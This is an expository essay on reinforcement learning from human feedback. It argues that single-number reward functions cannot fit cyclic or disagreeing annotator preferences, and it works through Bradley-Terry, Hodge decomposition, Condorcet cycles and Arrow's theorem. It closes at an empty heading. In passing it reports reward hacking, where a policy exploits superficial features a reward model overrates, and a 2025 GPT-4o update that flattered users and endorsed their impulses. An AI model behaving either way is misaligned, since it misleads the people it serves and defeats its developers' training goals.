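# Why scalar reward functions cannot represent contradictory human preferences

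## What a reward function assumes about preferences

A scalar reward function gives each answer to a prompt a single number, and a higher number means a better answer. Developers of AI chatbots use such functions to turn human judgments into a quantity that a training algorithm can maximise. People compare answers, a neural network learns to score answers in line with those comparisons, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. Economists have known since the middle of the twentieth century that numbers can represent preferences only when the preferences meet certain conditions. Human judgments of chatbot answers often don't meet these conditions.

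In MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, annotators say which of two answers to a prompt is better. One prompt is "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" The first answer rejects physical discipline altogether, and the second lists acceptable methods. Some annotators preferred the first answer and others preferred the second. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found conflicts like this in over 30% of the examples across MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and traced most of them to differences between people rather than labelling mistakes.

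Suppose the annotators split evenly on the pet question. A reward function gives each answer one number, so it can score the refusal higher, the list higher, or both the same. Two answers that every annotator found equally good would also get equal scores, so a tie cannot show that half the annotators preferred the refusal and half preferred the list.

### When numbers can stand for preferences

A preference relation is the set of all of a person's verdicts on pairs of options. A ≽ B means that the person finds A at least as good as B. If B ≽ A also holds, the person is indifferent between them; if not, the person strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. A function u that assigns a number to each option represents the relation if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B, so u alone is enough to recover every verdict.

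Such a function can exist only if the relation has two properties:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A reward function assumes that preferences are complete and transitive because it ranks outcomes by number, and numbers have both properties. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c.

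With finitely many options, the two properties are also enough. Let u(A) be the number of options that A is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If the person strictly prefers A, then u(A) also counts A itself, which u(B) does not, so u(A) > u(B).

A real-valued function cannot always represent complete and transitive preferences when the set of options is infinite. For example, a shopper might rank bundles of two goods by the quantity of the first and look at the second only to break exact ties. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no real-valued function represents them if the quantities can take any real value. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that, on reasonably well-behaved sets of options, a representing function exists if the preferences are also continuous, meaning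 roughly that tiny changes to two options never reverse a strict preference between them. Completeness and transitivity are enough for any set whose options can be listed one after another. Text answers form such a set in principle, because each is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet.

Debreu's numbers represent only the order of a person's preferences, so cubing them all leaves the represented preferences unchanged. Reinforcement learning also needs the sizes of the gaps between scores to be meaningful, because it maximises average reward, which depends on them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in 1947 how to derive such scores from preferences over lotteries, such as a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. They added two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity, in their sense, requires that when A ≻ B ≻ C, some gamble between A and C is better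 than B and some other gamble between them is worse. Independence requires that a person who prefers A to B still does so when each is mixed with the same chance of C. A person who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by the average of some score, and that score is fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback, describes this theorem as the designer's licence for building reward functions, and then lists places where its assumptions strain. People's preferences drift over time. The way a screen displays the choices influences which one people pick. An annotator's standards may shift in the course of a long session, while the training procedure treats each label as independent of the last. (The "reward hypothesis", the claim that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of such numbers, is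 a further and separate matter.)

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the theory on a large scale. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes its core as training a reward model on pooled pairwise preferences collected from many crowdworkers, then optimising the language model against that reward model.

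The developer shows annotators a prompt and two answers and asks which answer is better. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair. They could declare a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better.

**A fitted score.** A reward model is a scalar reward function that a neural network learns from these comparisons. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the probability of preferring A to B to depend only on the difference between their scores:

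P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the prompt in question, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that annotators actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

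and the developer averages it over the whole dataset.

The formula is easier to read in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of preferring A to the probability of preferring B. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores. If 70% of choices go to A and 30% to B, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), so the scores should differ by about 0.85. The loss, averaged over those choices, is lowest at this gap, where it is 0.61. It is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.95 if the model is overconfident and sets the gap at 3.

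The Bradley-Terry formula requires more than a consistent order of preferences. If annotators prefer A to B by 70 to 30 and B to C by 70 to 30, the reward gaps add up to 1.69, so the reward model must predict that they prefer A to C by about 84 to 16. Their actual choices between A and C may not match that prediction.

**An optimised policy.** A policy is the AI model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the usual setup the policy π maximises

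average r(answer) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. This KL penalty discourages the policy from wandering into strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The annotators' comparisons play no further part. Whatever the score has failed to keep, the policy cannot learn from it.

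Lambert and colleagues list several assumptions that this pipeline inherits from older fields, including that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured as quantities, and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. Contradictory preferences challenge the second assumption in three ways.

### Three kinds of contradiction

Preferences form a **cycle** when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An annotator might prefer a thorough answer to a brief one for its substance, the brief one to a witty one for its clarity, and the witty one to the thorough one because it is less tedious. Cycles violate transitivity, and no scalar reward function r can represent them because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) greater than itself.

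**Disagreement** is a stable difference between people, as when one annotator would always choose the refusal on the pet question and another would always choose the list. Both may have complete and transitive preferences, but developers who pool their labels wrongly assume that one preference relation describes everybody. The representation theorems don't need this assumption because they concern a single chooser. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before pooling, which records a three-to-one split for A simply as a preference for A. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual label, then tested whether the gap between two responses' scores could distinguish pairs on which annotators disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores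 0.5.

**Incomparability** means that a person prefers neither of two options and does not find them equally good, which violates completeness. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better. A reader may have no answer. If she found the poems exactly equal, improving a clumsy line in the first would make her prefer it. If she still cannot choose after that change, the poems are incomparable for her. A score can still respect all the preferences she does have if they contain no cycles, but it will also rank or tie the pairs she could not compare, without distinguishing them from the pairs she could.

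The labelling form can hide cycles and incomparability before any model is trained. MultiPref let annotators mark a tie, and those who could not compare the answers would presumably have had to do so. HelpSteer2 asked annotators to score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Annotators could not report a cycle or an incomparability with these scores, because numbers are already in order.

The three cases also call for different remedies. Giving each person their own reward function would deal with disagreement but not with the other two cases. The cases are still related, because majority voting among people with consistent preferences can produce a cycle.

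### Which reward signals developers use now

RLHF with a single learned score is now only part of training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside two other families: verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, and rubric rewards, for which a language model grades an answer against written criteria. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe all three, often within one system.

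The argument mostly does not apply to automatic checks. In training *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA rewarded structured output only when it exactly matched the required format, and people do not disagree about whether output matches a format. The argument applies again when a developer decides how much the check should count. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out, verifying correctness does not settle what to reward or by how much, since one might also want to reward style or length.

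The argument applies in full to learned preference scores, which remain in use. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Several developers, however, have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that reason in writing about the answers before giving a verdict. They report doing so mainly to resist reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit superficial features that the reward model scores highly. *GLM-5* (2026), for instance, combines rule-based rewards, conventional outcome reward models and generative ones, on the grounds that the conventional models are efficient but easier to exploit, while the generative ones are more robust but noisier.

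A generative judge that looks at two answers together could in principle register a cycle, but developers reduce its verdicts to one number per answer, so any cycle is lost. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the judge compared sixteen answers to a prompt in a loop, each with the next and the last with the first, and gave both answers in each pair a helpfulness score. NVIDIA then averaged each answer's two scores. Even if every answer had beaten the next one all the way round, the training algorithm would have received only sixteen numbers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs and aggregates the scores in the same way. The judge for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs a win rate, also a single number.

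Grading answers with a rubric delays their reduction to a single number but does not prevent it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional scalar reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. But the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of a group of answers, so each answer still needs a single number. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a software environment will respond. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the developers multiply the mean grade by five, then combine the result with an automatic check in a nine-to-one ratio. Grades of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 give the same rubric reward, 17, as grades of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4. If two users would choose differently between such predictions, their disagreement has no effect on the rubric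 reward.

It is hard to tell how widely this holds across the industry. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document them only in part.

When several signals are combined into one reward, their weights decide every conflict between them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where this went wrong. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update's training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update's changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that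 together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

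## Why one score per answer cannot fit a cycle

No scalar reward function can fit a cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. The same argument applies to cycles of any length and to any function that gives each answer one number, so more labels, a larger network or a different training loss would not help.

This argument uses only the direction of each preference. A Bradley-Terry reward model also has to match its strength, so it can fail to fit comparisons that contain no cycle.

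### Score differences around a loop add to zero

Write ℓ(A,B) for the log-odds of preferring A to B, which Bradley-Terry sets equal to r(A) − r(B). Swapping the answers changes the sign. Adding the log-odds around a loop of three answers gives

ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel and the total on the left, the cycle sum, must be zero. If annotators' choices give a nonzero cycle sum, no set of scores reproduces those choices under Bradley-Terry.

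*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse, that suitable scores exist if the cycle sum is zero around every loop. In the proof, one answer is chosen as a reference and scored zero. The score of any other answer is the sum of the log-odds along a chain of compared pairs leading from it to the reference. Two different chains must give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a loop, and loops add to zero. Each answer therefore gets a single score, and the difference between the scores of two compared answers is exactly their log-odds. The scores are unique except that the same constant can be added to all of them. The result requires that some chain of comparisons connects every answer to every other, and that no comparison is unanimous, since the log-odds of a certain choice are infinite.

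Exchange rates obey the same condition. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that each currency can have a single value only if nobody can profit by changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars. Taking logarithms turns the product of the three rates into a sum, which is zero when there is no profit. Jiang and colleagues found no discrepancy in published rates between seven currencies beyond the computer's rounding error. Traders have a motive to find and close any gap between exchange rates, but nobody profits from correcting inconsistent annotator preferences, so there is no similar reason to expect cycle sums of zero in preference data.

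If annotators have compared every pair, checking loops of three is enough. Diagonals cut any longer loop into triangles, and when the triangles are added together, each diagonal counts once in each direction and cancels. This shortcut can fail when comparisons are missing. Jiang and colleagues give an example where a loop of six options does not add to zero even though every triangle does.

### Counting what the scores leave out

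A set of n answers has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and the log-odds for each pair could in principle take any value. A reward model fits these log-odds with n scores, but only the differences between scores affect its predictions, so it has n−1 free numbers. With ten answers, there are 45 log-odds and 9 free score differences. The other 36 dimensions correspond to 36 independent sums of log-odds around cycles, all of which must be zero under the Bradley-Terry model.

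Scores can cover only 2/n of the dimensions, a share that shrinks from two-thirds for three answers to a fifth for ten and a fiftieth for a hundred. An exact fit would therefore be very unlikely unless something about human judgment produced it. But the count doesn't measure the size of the misfit. With ten answers, all 36 cycle sums could be nonzero and still be tiny.

When some pairs are missing, the number of independent cycle sums is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of answers, plus one. For a prompt with only two answers this is zero, because a cycle needs at least three. A reward model could then match the log-odds for that prompt perfectly, whatever people prefer among other answers. Developers who collect one pair of answers per prompt therefore cannot conclude from a good fit that annotators' preferences are free of cycles. The policy will later generate other answers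 to the same prompt, and the reward model will have to score all of them on one scale.

### The loss from a two-to-one cycle

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers to one prompt. In the pooled preferences, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Pooled preferences like these can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Each of the three log-odds is log 2, about 0.69, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, about 2.08.

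If annotators judge all the pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to this cycle gives all three answers the same score and predicts 1/2 for every pair. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate. Here each answer wins two-thirds of the time against one rival and one-third of the time against the other, an average of one half. Equal scores give every answer that win rate, and no other scores minimize the loss, except those that add the same constant to all three.

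A model that predicted the true probabilities would have an average loss of

−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) ≈ 0.637

whereas a prediction of 1/2 has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. The difference is about 0.057 nats per comparison, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Collecting more labels would not reduce it. The fitted model does exactly as well as one that has never seen a label, although the annotators' choices are fairly predictable: someone who knew the cycle could guess the preferred answer two times out of three.

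Ranking the answers would fit the data worse than giving them equal scores. Suppose the scores are 2 log 2 for A, log 2 for B and 0 for C. These match the first two comparisons exactly, but they imply that A beats C 80% of the time, when it wins only a third of the time. The average loss above the minimum rises to 0.170 nats, three times its value with equal scores.

The tied scores look like indifference, as with the evenly split annotators on the pet question. When a developer trains a policy on those scores with the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the three answers the same relative probabilities as before training, so the comparisons between them have no effect.

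### Splitting preferences into a score part and a cyclic part

Most real data will mix consistent preferences with cyclic ones. Jiang and colleagues show how to separate the two using a result from geometry called the Hodge decomposition. Any set of log-odds is the sum of a score part and a cyclic part, which no scores can reproduce. The score part is the set of score differences closest to the data in squared distance.

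If annotators compared every pair equally often, the scores are simple averages:

s(A) = (1/n) × (the sum of A's log-odds against all the other answers)

The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting these score differences. In it, each answer's log-odds against the other answers add to zero, so any advantage over some of them comes with an equal disadvantage against others. With three answers, the cyclic part is the cycle sum divided equally among the three comparisons. The two-to-one cycle has a score part of zero, so it is entirely cyclic.

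The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole. The cyclic part can therefore be said to account for, say, 10% of a dataset. Jiang and colleagues use its size to check the ranking. If the cyclic part is small, the scores explain the data well, but if it is large, they see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycles. They also warn against treating the cyclic part as noise by default.

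Recent work on AI training uses the same split. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) compute each answer's score by the same kind of average, weighted by how often the original model writes each rival answer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that, under two assumptions, the split is unique for any preference function, and uses the split to build a model that can fit both parts.

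Training a reward model approximately recovers the score part of this decomposition, even though the developer never calculates it. Xing proves that when the log-odds are small, the Bradley-Terry scores approximately equal the scores in the score part, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the largest log-odds. This is because the logistic curve is almost straight near its middle, where σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, so matching probabilities is nearly the same as matching log-odds by least squares. Training therefore approximately projects the data onto the space of score differences and discards the rest.

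The projection gives more weight to pairs that annotators judge more often. If the preferences are consistent, this makes no difference once there are enough labels, because the same scores fit every pair. If they are cyclic, the weighting can decide the ranking. Take the two-to-one cycle again, and suppose the developer collects twice as many labels for A against B as for each of the other pairs. The best fit is no longer a tie, but ranks A first, C second and B last. Doubling the labels for B against C instead would put B first, and doubling those for C against A would put C first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in all three cases.

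**What the lost part costs.** Xing also derives a rule for the loss that remains after the best fit:

cost per comparison ≈ 1/8 × (the average square of the cyclic part)

Near its minimum, the loss on a pair rises by about p(1−p)/2 times the squared error in the log-odds, where p is the probability of choosing the first answer. The factor of one-eighth is the value of p(1−p)/2 at p = 1/2. For the two-to-one cycle, this approximation gives (log 2)² / 8 ≈ 0.060 nats, close to the true figure of 0.057.

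The rule is an approximation for small log-odds, but Dong and colleagues show that the same expression is an upper limit on the error of the best fit for log-odds of any size, because p(1−p) is never more than a quarter. They also prove a lower limit based on the squared cycle sums, which applies to any scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the data. This lower limit is looser, at about 0.018 nats in this example.

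Xing tested the rule on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The test ranked whole models instead of individual answers. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models, which give 43 independent cycle sums. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Random variation in votes creates some apparent cycles even when one score per model determines the odds of every vote, so Xing simulated votes from the fitted scores to estimate how large a cyclic part chance alone would produce. It averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in less than 1% of simulations.

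The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, against the 0.0038 predicted by the one-eighth rule. The measured loss is about one twenty-fourth of the loss in the two-to-one cycle, and Xing estimates that it would fall to about 0.0013 bits without sampling noise. The evidence for any cyclic part also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. A single score per model therefore comes very close to fitting the comparisons between whole models. The result is much weaker evidence about reward models, which have to score individual answers to the same prompt, because each model's win rate in the Arena averages over many prompts and voters.

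### A wrong ranking without a majority cycle

A small average loss can still change which answer comes first. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true merits are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, all multiplied by a small constant. Xing derives these numbers from annotators who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the cause.

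Most annotators prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C, so the majorities do not form a cycle. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other answers. But the cycle sum is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5. Dividing this equally among the three comparisons gives each a cyclic part of 5/3, and subtracting that part leaves the score part.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Cyclic part | Score part |
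|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 5/3 | −2/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| C over A | −1 | 5/3 | −8/3 |

With C's score set to zero, B scores 10/3 and A scores 8/3. The reward model ranks B above A, although a majority prefers A and A is truly better. The model uses one score per answer in every comparison, so B's large lead over C raises the same score that the model uses to compare B with A.

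The effect does not depend on tiny differences in preference. With a constant of 0.4, about 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. The exact Bradley-Terry fit scores A at 0.98 and B at 1.11, so it predicts that 53% prefer B to A. Xing reports that the ranking is still reversed at this scale. With equal sampling, the fit ranks answers by their average win rate. B cannot beat C more than 100% of the time, so A returns to first place once the constant passes about 0.63, at which point 65% prefer A to B.

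The table also shows that, for small log-odds, the fitted order of two answers contradicts the majority when the cyclic part of their comparison is larger than the score part and has the opposite sign. Answers with nearly equal scores are therefore the most vulnerable to reversal. Jiang and colleagues found this instability when they ranked six films from Netflix ratings. *Witness* and *October Sky* had almost the same score, and their order depended on how the researchers measured preference. In two of the loops containing this pair, the average cyclic flow was more than three times the gap between the two scores.

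A majority cycle always produces a non-zero cycle sum, because every log-odds around the loop is positive. It also means that no scalar reward function can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair. A non-zero cycle sum on its own rules out only an exact Bradley-Terry fit. In Xing's example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would agree with every majority. Training does not produce that order because it fits the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

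A non-zero cycle sum may come from a mistaken assumption about the curve that links scores to choices. Suppose each answer does have a single score, but the choice probabilities follow the normal distribution's curve instead of the logistic one. Then 84% of people choose the higher-scoring answer when the scores differ by 1, and 98% do when they differ by 2. For answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds are 1.67 for each neighbouring pair and 3.76 for the outer pair, which gives a cycle sum of −0.42. With the normal curve, the scores would fit these choices exactly. Koriyama and Liang note that the part of the log-odds that scores cannot reproduce stays small as long as the true curve is close to the logistic one.

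This repair does not work for Xing's three answers. B must score above C, so A's lead over C must be larger than its lead over B. On any curve that rises with the score gap, more annotators should then prefer A to C than prefer A to B, but in the example the two figures are equal.

### Why a richer network does not remove the cycle

A neural network calculates each answer's score from features of the text instead of storing a separate score for every answer, so better features might let it fit the data more closely. Dong and colleagues divide the part of a reward model's loss above the unavoidable minimum into two terms. The first is the loss from treating different answers as the same because the features do not distinguish them. The second is the loss from inconsistent preferences among answers that the features do distinguish.

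For example, suppose that in the two-to-one cycle A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). A network that uses only the first feature must give A and C equal scores, because both have the value 1. It therefore predicts 1/2 for that pair, although C wins two-thirds of the time. A network that uses both features can give all three answers different scores, but the cycle still prevents an exact fit. In both cases the best prediction is 1/2 for every pair and the loss is 0.057 nats, so the extra feature only moves the loss from the first term to the second.

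Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As they added dimensions to the features, the loss from merging answers fell and the loss from inconsistency rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If the larger set of features contains all the information in the smaller one, a perfectly fitted model could ignore the additions, so its total loss could not rise. Any rise must come from imperfect fitting or from larger sets that lack some of the information in the smaller ones. The experiments therefore suggest that inconsistency becomes a larger share of the remaining loss as features improve, but they do not show that a reward model should use poor features.

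Some developers avoid training a separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the annotators' comparisons. The constraint remains, because the method treats the policy itself as a source of scores. The implied score of an answer is

β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π₀ is the model before training and β again sets the price of moving away from it. DPO predicts preferences from the difference between two of these scores, so its predicted log-odds also add to zero around every loop, and Dong and colleagues extend their results to it. To predict 2/3 on all three comparisons, a model would have to use something other than the difference between two fixed scores, for instance by taking both answers as input together.

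## How consistent people produce inconsistent group preferences

The two-to-one cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in the 1780s that three people with ordinary rankings can produce it. Suppose three annotators each rank three answers to a prompt from best to worst.

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
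|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

Each annotator's preferences are complete and transitive, so a reward function could represent each annotator individually. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with a third of the population holding each ranking. In that version the cycle exists in the whole population, so hiring more annotators would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

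If every annotator ranks three answers consistently, the majorities in a group cycle cannot all exceed 2/3. Each annotator can agree with at most two of the verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three would be a cycle in one person's preferences. The three pooled probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, so the smallest is at most 2/3. For the same reason, four annotators cannot form a strict majority cycle over three answers, because each majority would need three votes, nine in total, and four annotators can supply only eight. They can form a cycle over four answers, in which each answer beats the next by three votes to one.

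Even when nobody disagrees about the order, pooling can produce preferences that no scores fit. Suppose half the annotators have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, while the other half find the three equally good and choose at random. Each half fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the pooled data, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two figures imply that A should beat C 83% of the time. There is no majority cycle, but the cycle sum is about 0.55, so no set of scores reproduces the pooled probabilities.

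### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majority voting fails on Condorcet's example because it returns no ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result in 1951, and gave it its usual form in 1963. Take at least three answers and a finite group of at least two annotators, each of whom ranks the answers, with ties allowed. A rule turns these rankings into one complete and transitive ranking for the group. Arrow considered four conditions on the rule:

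- **Unrestricted domain:** it produces a group ranking whatever rankings the annotators have.
- **Unanimity:** if every annotator strictly prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each annotator ranks A and B.
- **No dictator:** there is no annotator whose strict preferences always become the group's.

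No rule satisfies all four. The theorem applies to reward models because a developer who fits one reward function to several people's rankings is using a rule for combining them, even if no one chose it deliberately. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model is a way of combining preferences as well as a form of statistical estimation.

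Bradley-Terry training violates independence. When every pair of answers is sampled equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate, which Halpern and colleagues identify with the Borda count, a voting rule. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the reward model puts B first. Now suppose one of the three moves C to the top of their ranking, and the two who ranked B first move C to the bottom of theirs. Each annotator still ranks A and B in the same order, and three out of five still prefer A. But A's average win rate is now 70% and B's is 60%, so the reward model puts A first.

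Whether this is a defect is debatable. In the original rankings, two annotators put A below C as well as below B, which might mean that they disliked A strongly. The average win rate uses that information, but Arrow's condition rules out using it. On the other hand, C is just an answer the developer happened to sample, and it seems odd for the order of A and B to depend on it.

The theorem does not imply that cycles are common, because unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, including ones that may never occur. It also does not rule out giving each annotator a separate reward function, and it applies only to rules that use rankings alone. If developers could measure how much each answer matters to each person on a common scale, they could add up the scores, and the order of A and B would depend only on people's scores for A and B. Comparison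 labels do not supply such a scale. The log-odds of one person's choices measure how reliably she picks A over B, but two people who choose equally reliably may care about the difference to very different degrees.

### When a reward function can match every majority

Liu and colleagues require only that a reward function give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair. This is a weaker requirement than Bradley-Terry's because the margin can be any size. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a function exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

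No scalar reward function can represent a cycle, for the reason given in the previous section. If there is no cycle, we can construct the scores by starting with any answer and repeatedly moving to one that beats it. This path never returns to an answer it has visited, so it must end at one that beats all the others. We give that answer the top score, remove it, and repeat the process with the rest. A fitted reward model may still rank the answers differently, as Xing's three-answer example showed.

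Checking every set of three answers is enough to find out whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Longer cycles reduce to cycles of three in the same way.

To estimate how likely cycles are, Liu and colleagues need a model of where rankings come from. In the simplest, each annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. They also use the Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on down the list. With at least three annotators, and weights that stay within fixed bounds, they prove that

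P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where n is the number of answers and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. The chance of having no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as answers are added.

The argument is simplest for three annotators when all rankings are equally likely. The annotators can rank any three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Only 12 of these produce a cycle: six ways to assign Condorcet's three rankings to the annotators, and six ways to assign their mirror images. The chance of a cycle is therefore 1/18. If n answers are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18) to the power n/3. The chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 43% with 30 answers and at least 85% with 100. The true figures are higher because overlapping groups of three can also contain cycles.

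### How much the result says about reward models

Cycles can be uncommon even when at least one is almost certain to exist. Under the same assumptions, an average of one in 18 sets of three answers forms a cycle, whether there are 30 answers or 3,000. A hundred answers contain 161,700 sets of three, of which about 9,000 would form cycles. So the theorem rules out a reward function that agrees with every majority, but it doesn't show how often the best one disagrees. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few answers in practice. Larger sets of answers still matter because a reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, which may be far more than annotators ever saw.

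The model of rankings is a bigger problem for applying the theorem. In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a reward function can represent the population's pooled preferences perfectly. The cycles appear only because a small group is an imperfect sample of that population. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, while 101 annotators do so less than 0.1% of the time.

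Equal weights are a special case because every pair is then exactly tied in the population, so chance decides each majority however many annotators there are. The probability of a cycle among three answers rises from 5.6% with three annotators to about 8.8% in a very large group, but the majorities become very narrow, so the loss shrinks. Applying the one-eighth rule from the previous section to these random majorities gives an average loss of about 1/(18m) nats per comparison for m annotators. With 100 annotators this is about 0.0006 nats, a hundredth of the loss in Condorcet's example.

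The theorem shows that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows while the number of annotators stays fixed. Dong and colleagues mistakenly say that it is the number of annotators that grows. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when both numbers grow.

The importance of these cycles depends on whose preferences the developer wants to capture. If the developer wants to respect the majorities within a particular panel, a cycle in that panel is a real conflict. If the panel is meant to represent a larger population, the cycles in the Luce model are sampling error, and the developer wants a reward model that smooths them out.

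Developers can make cycles with narrow majorities worse by training on majority votes, a practice that Halpern and colleagues report in many prominent systems. Suppose they replace each pair's labels in Condorcet's example with the majority's choice. The training data then contain a cycle in which each answer always beats the next. Equal scores are still the best fit, and they still predict 1/2 for every pair, but the loss above the minimum for these labels rises from 0.057 to 0.693 nats. It would reach the same 0.693 nats if each majority were only 51%, because every label would still be replaced with the majority's choice.

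Lasting cycles require groups of people whose rankings differ systematically, as in Condorcet's three camps. To allow for such groups, Liu and colleagues also simulated populations with every possible mix of the six ways to rank three answers, treating all mixes as equally likely. About 6% of the mixes contained a majority cycle, which adding more annotators would not remove. But real populations do not draw their mix of rankings at random, so the 6% does not predict how often cycles would occur among real annotators.

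### What a more detailed representation exposes

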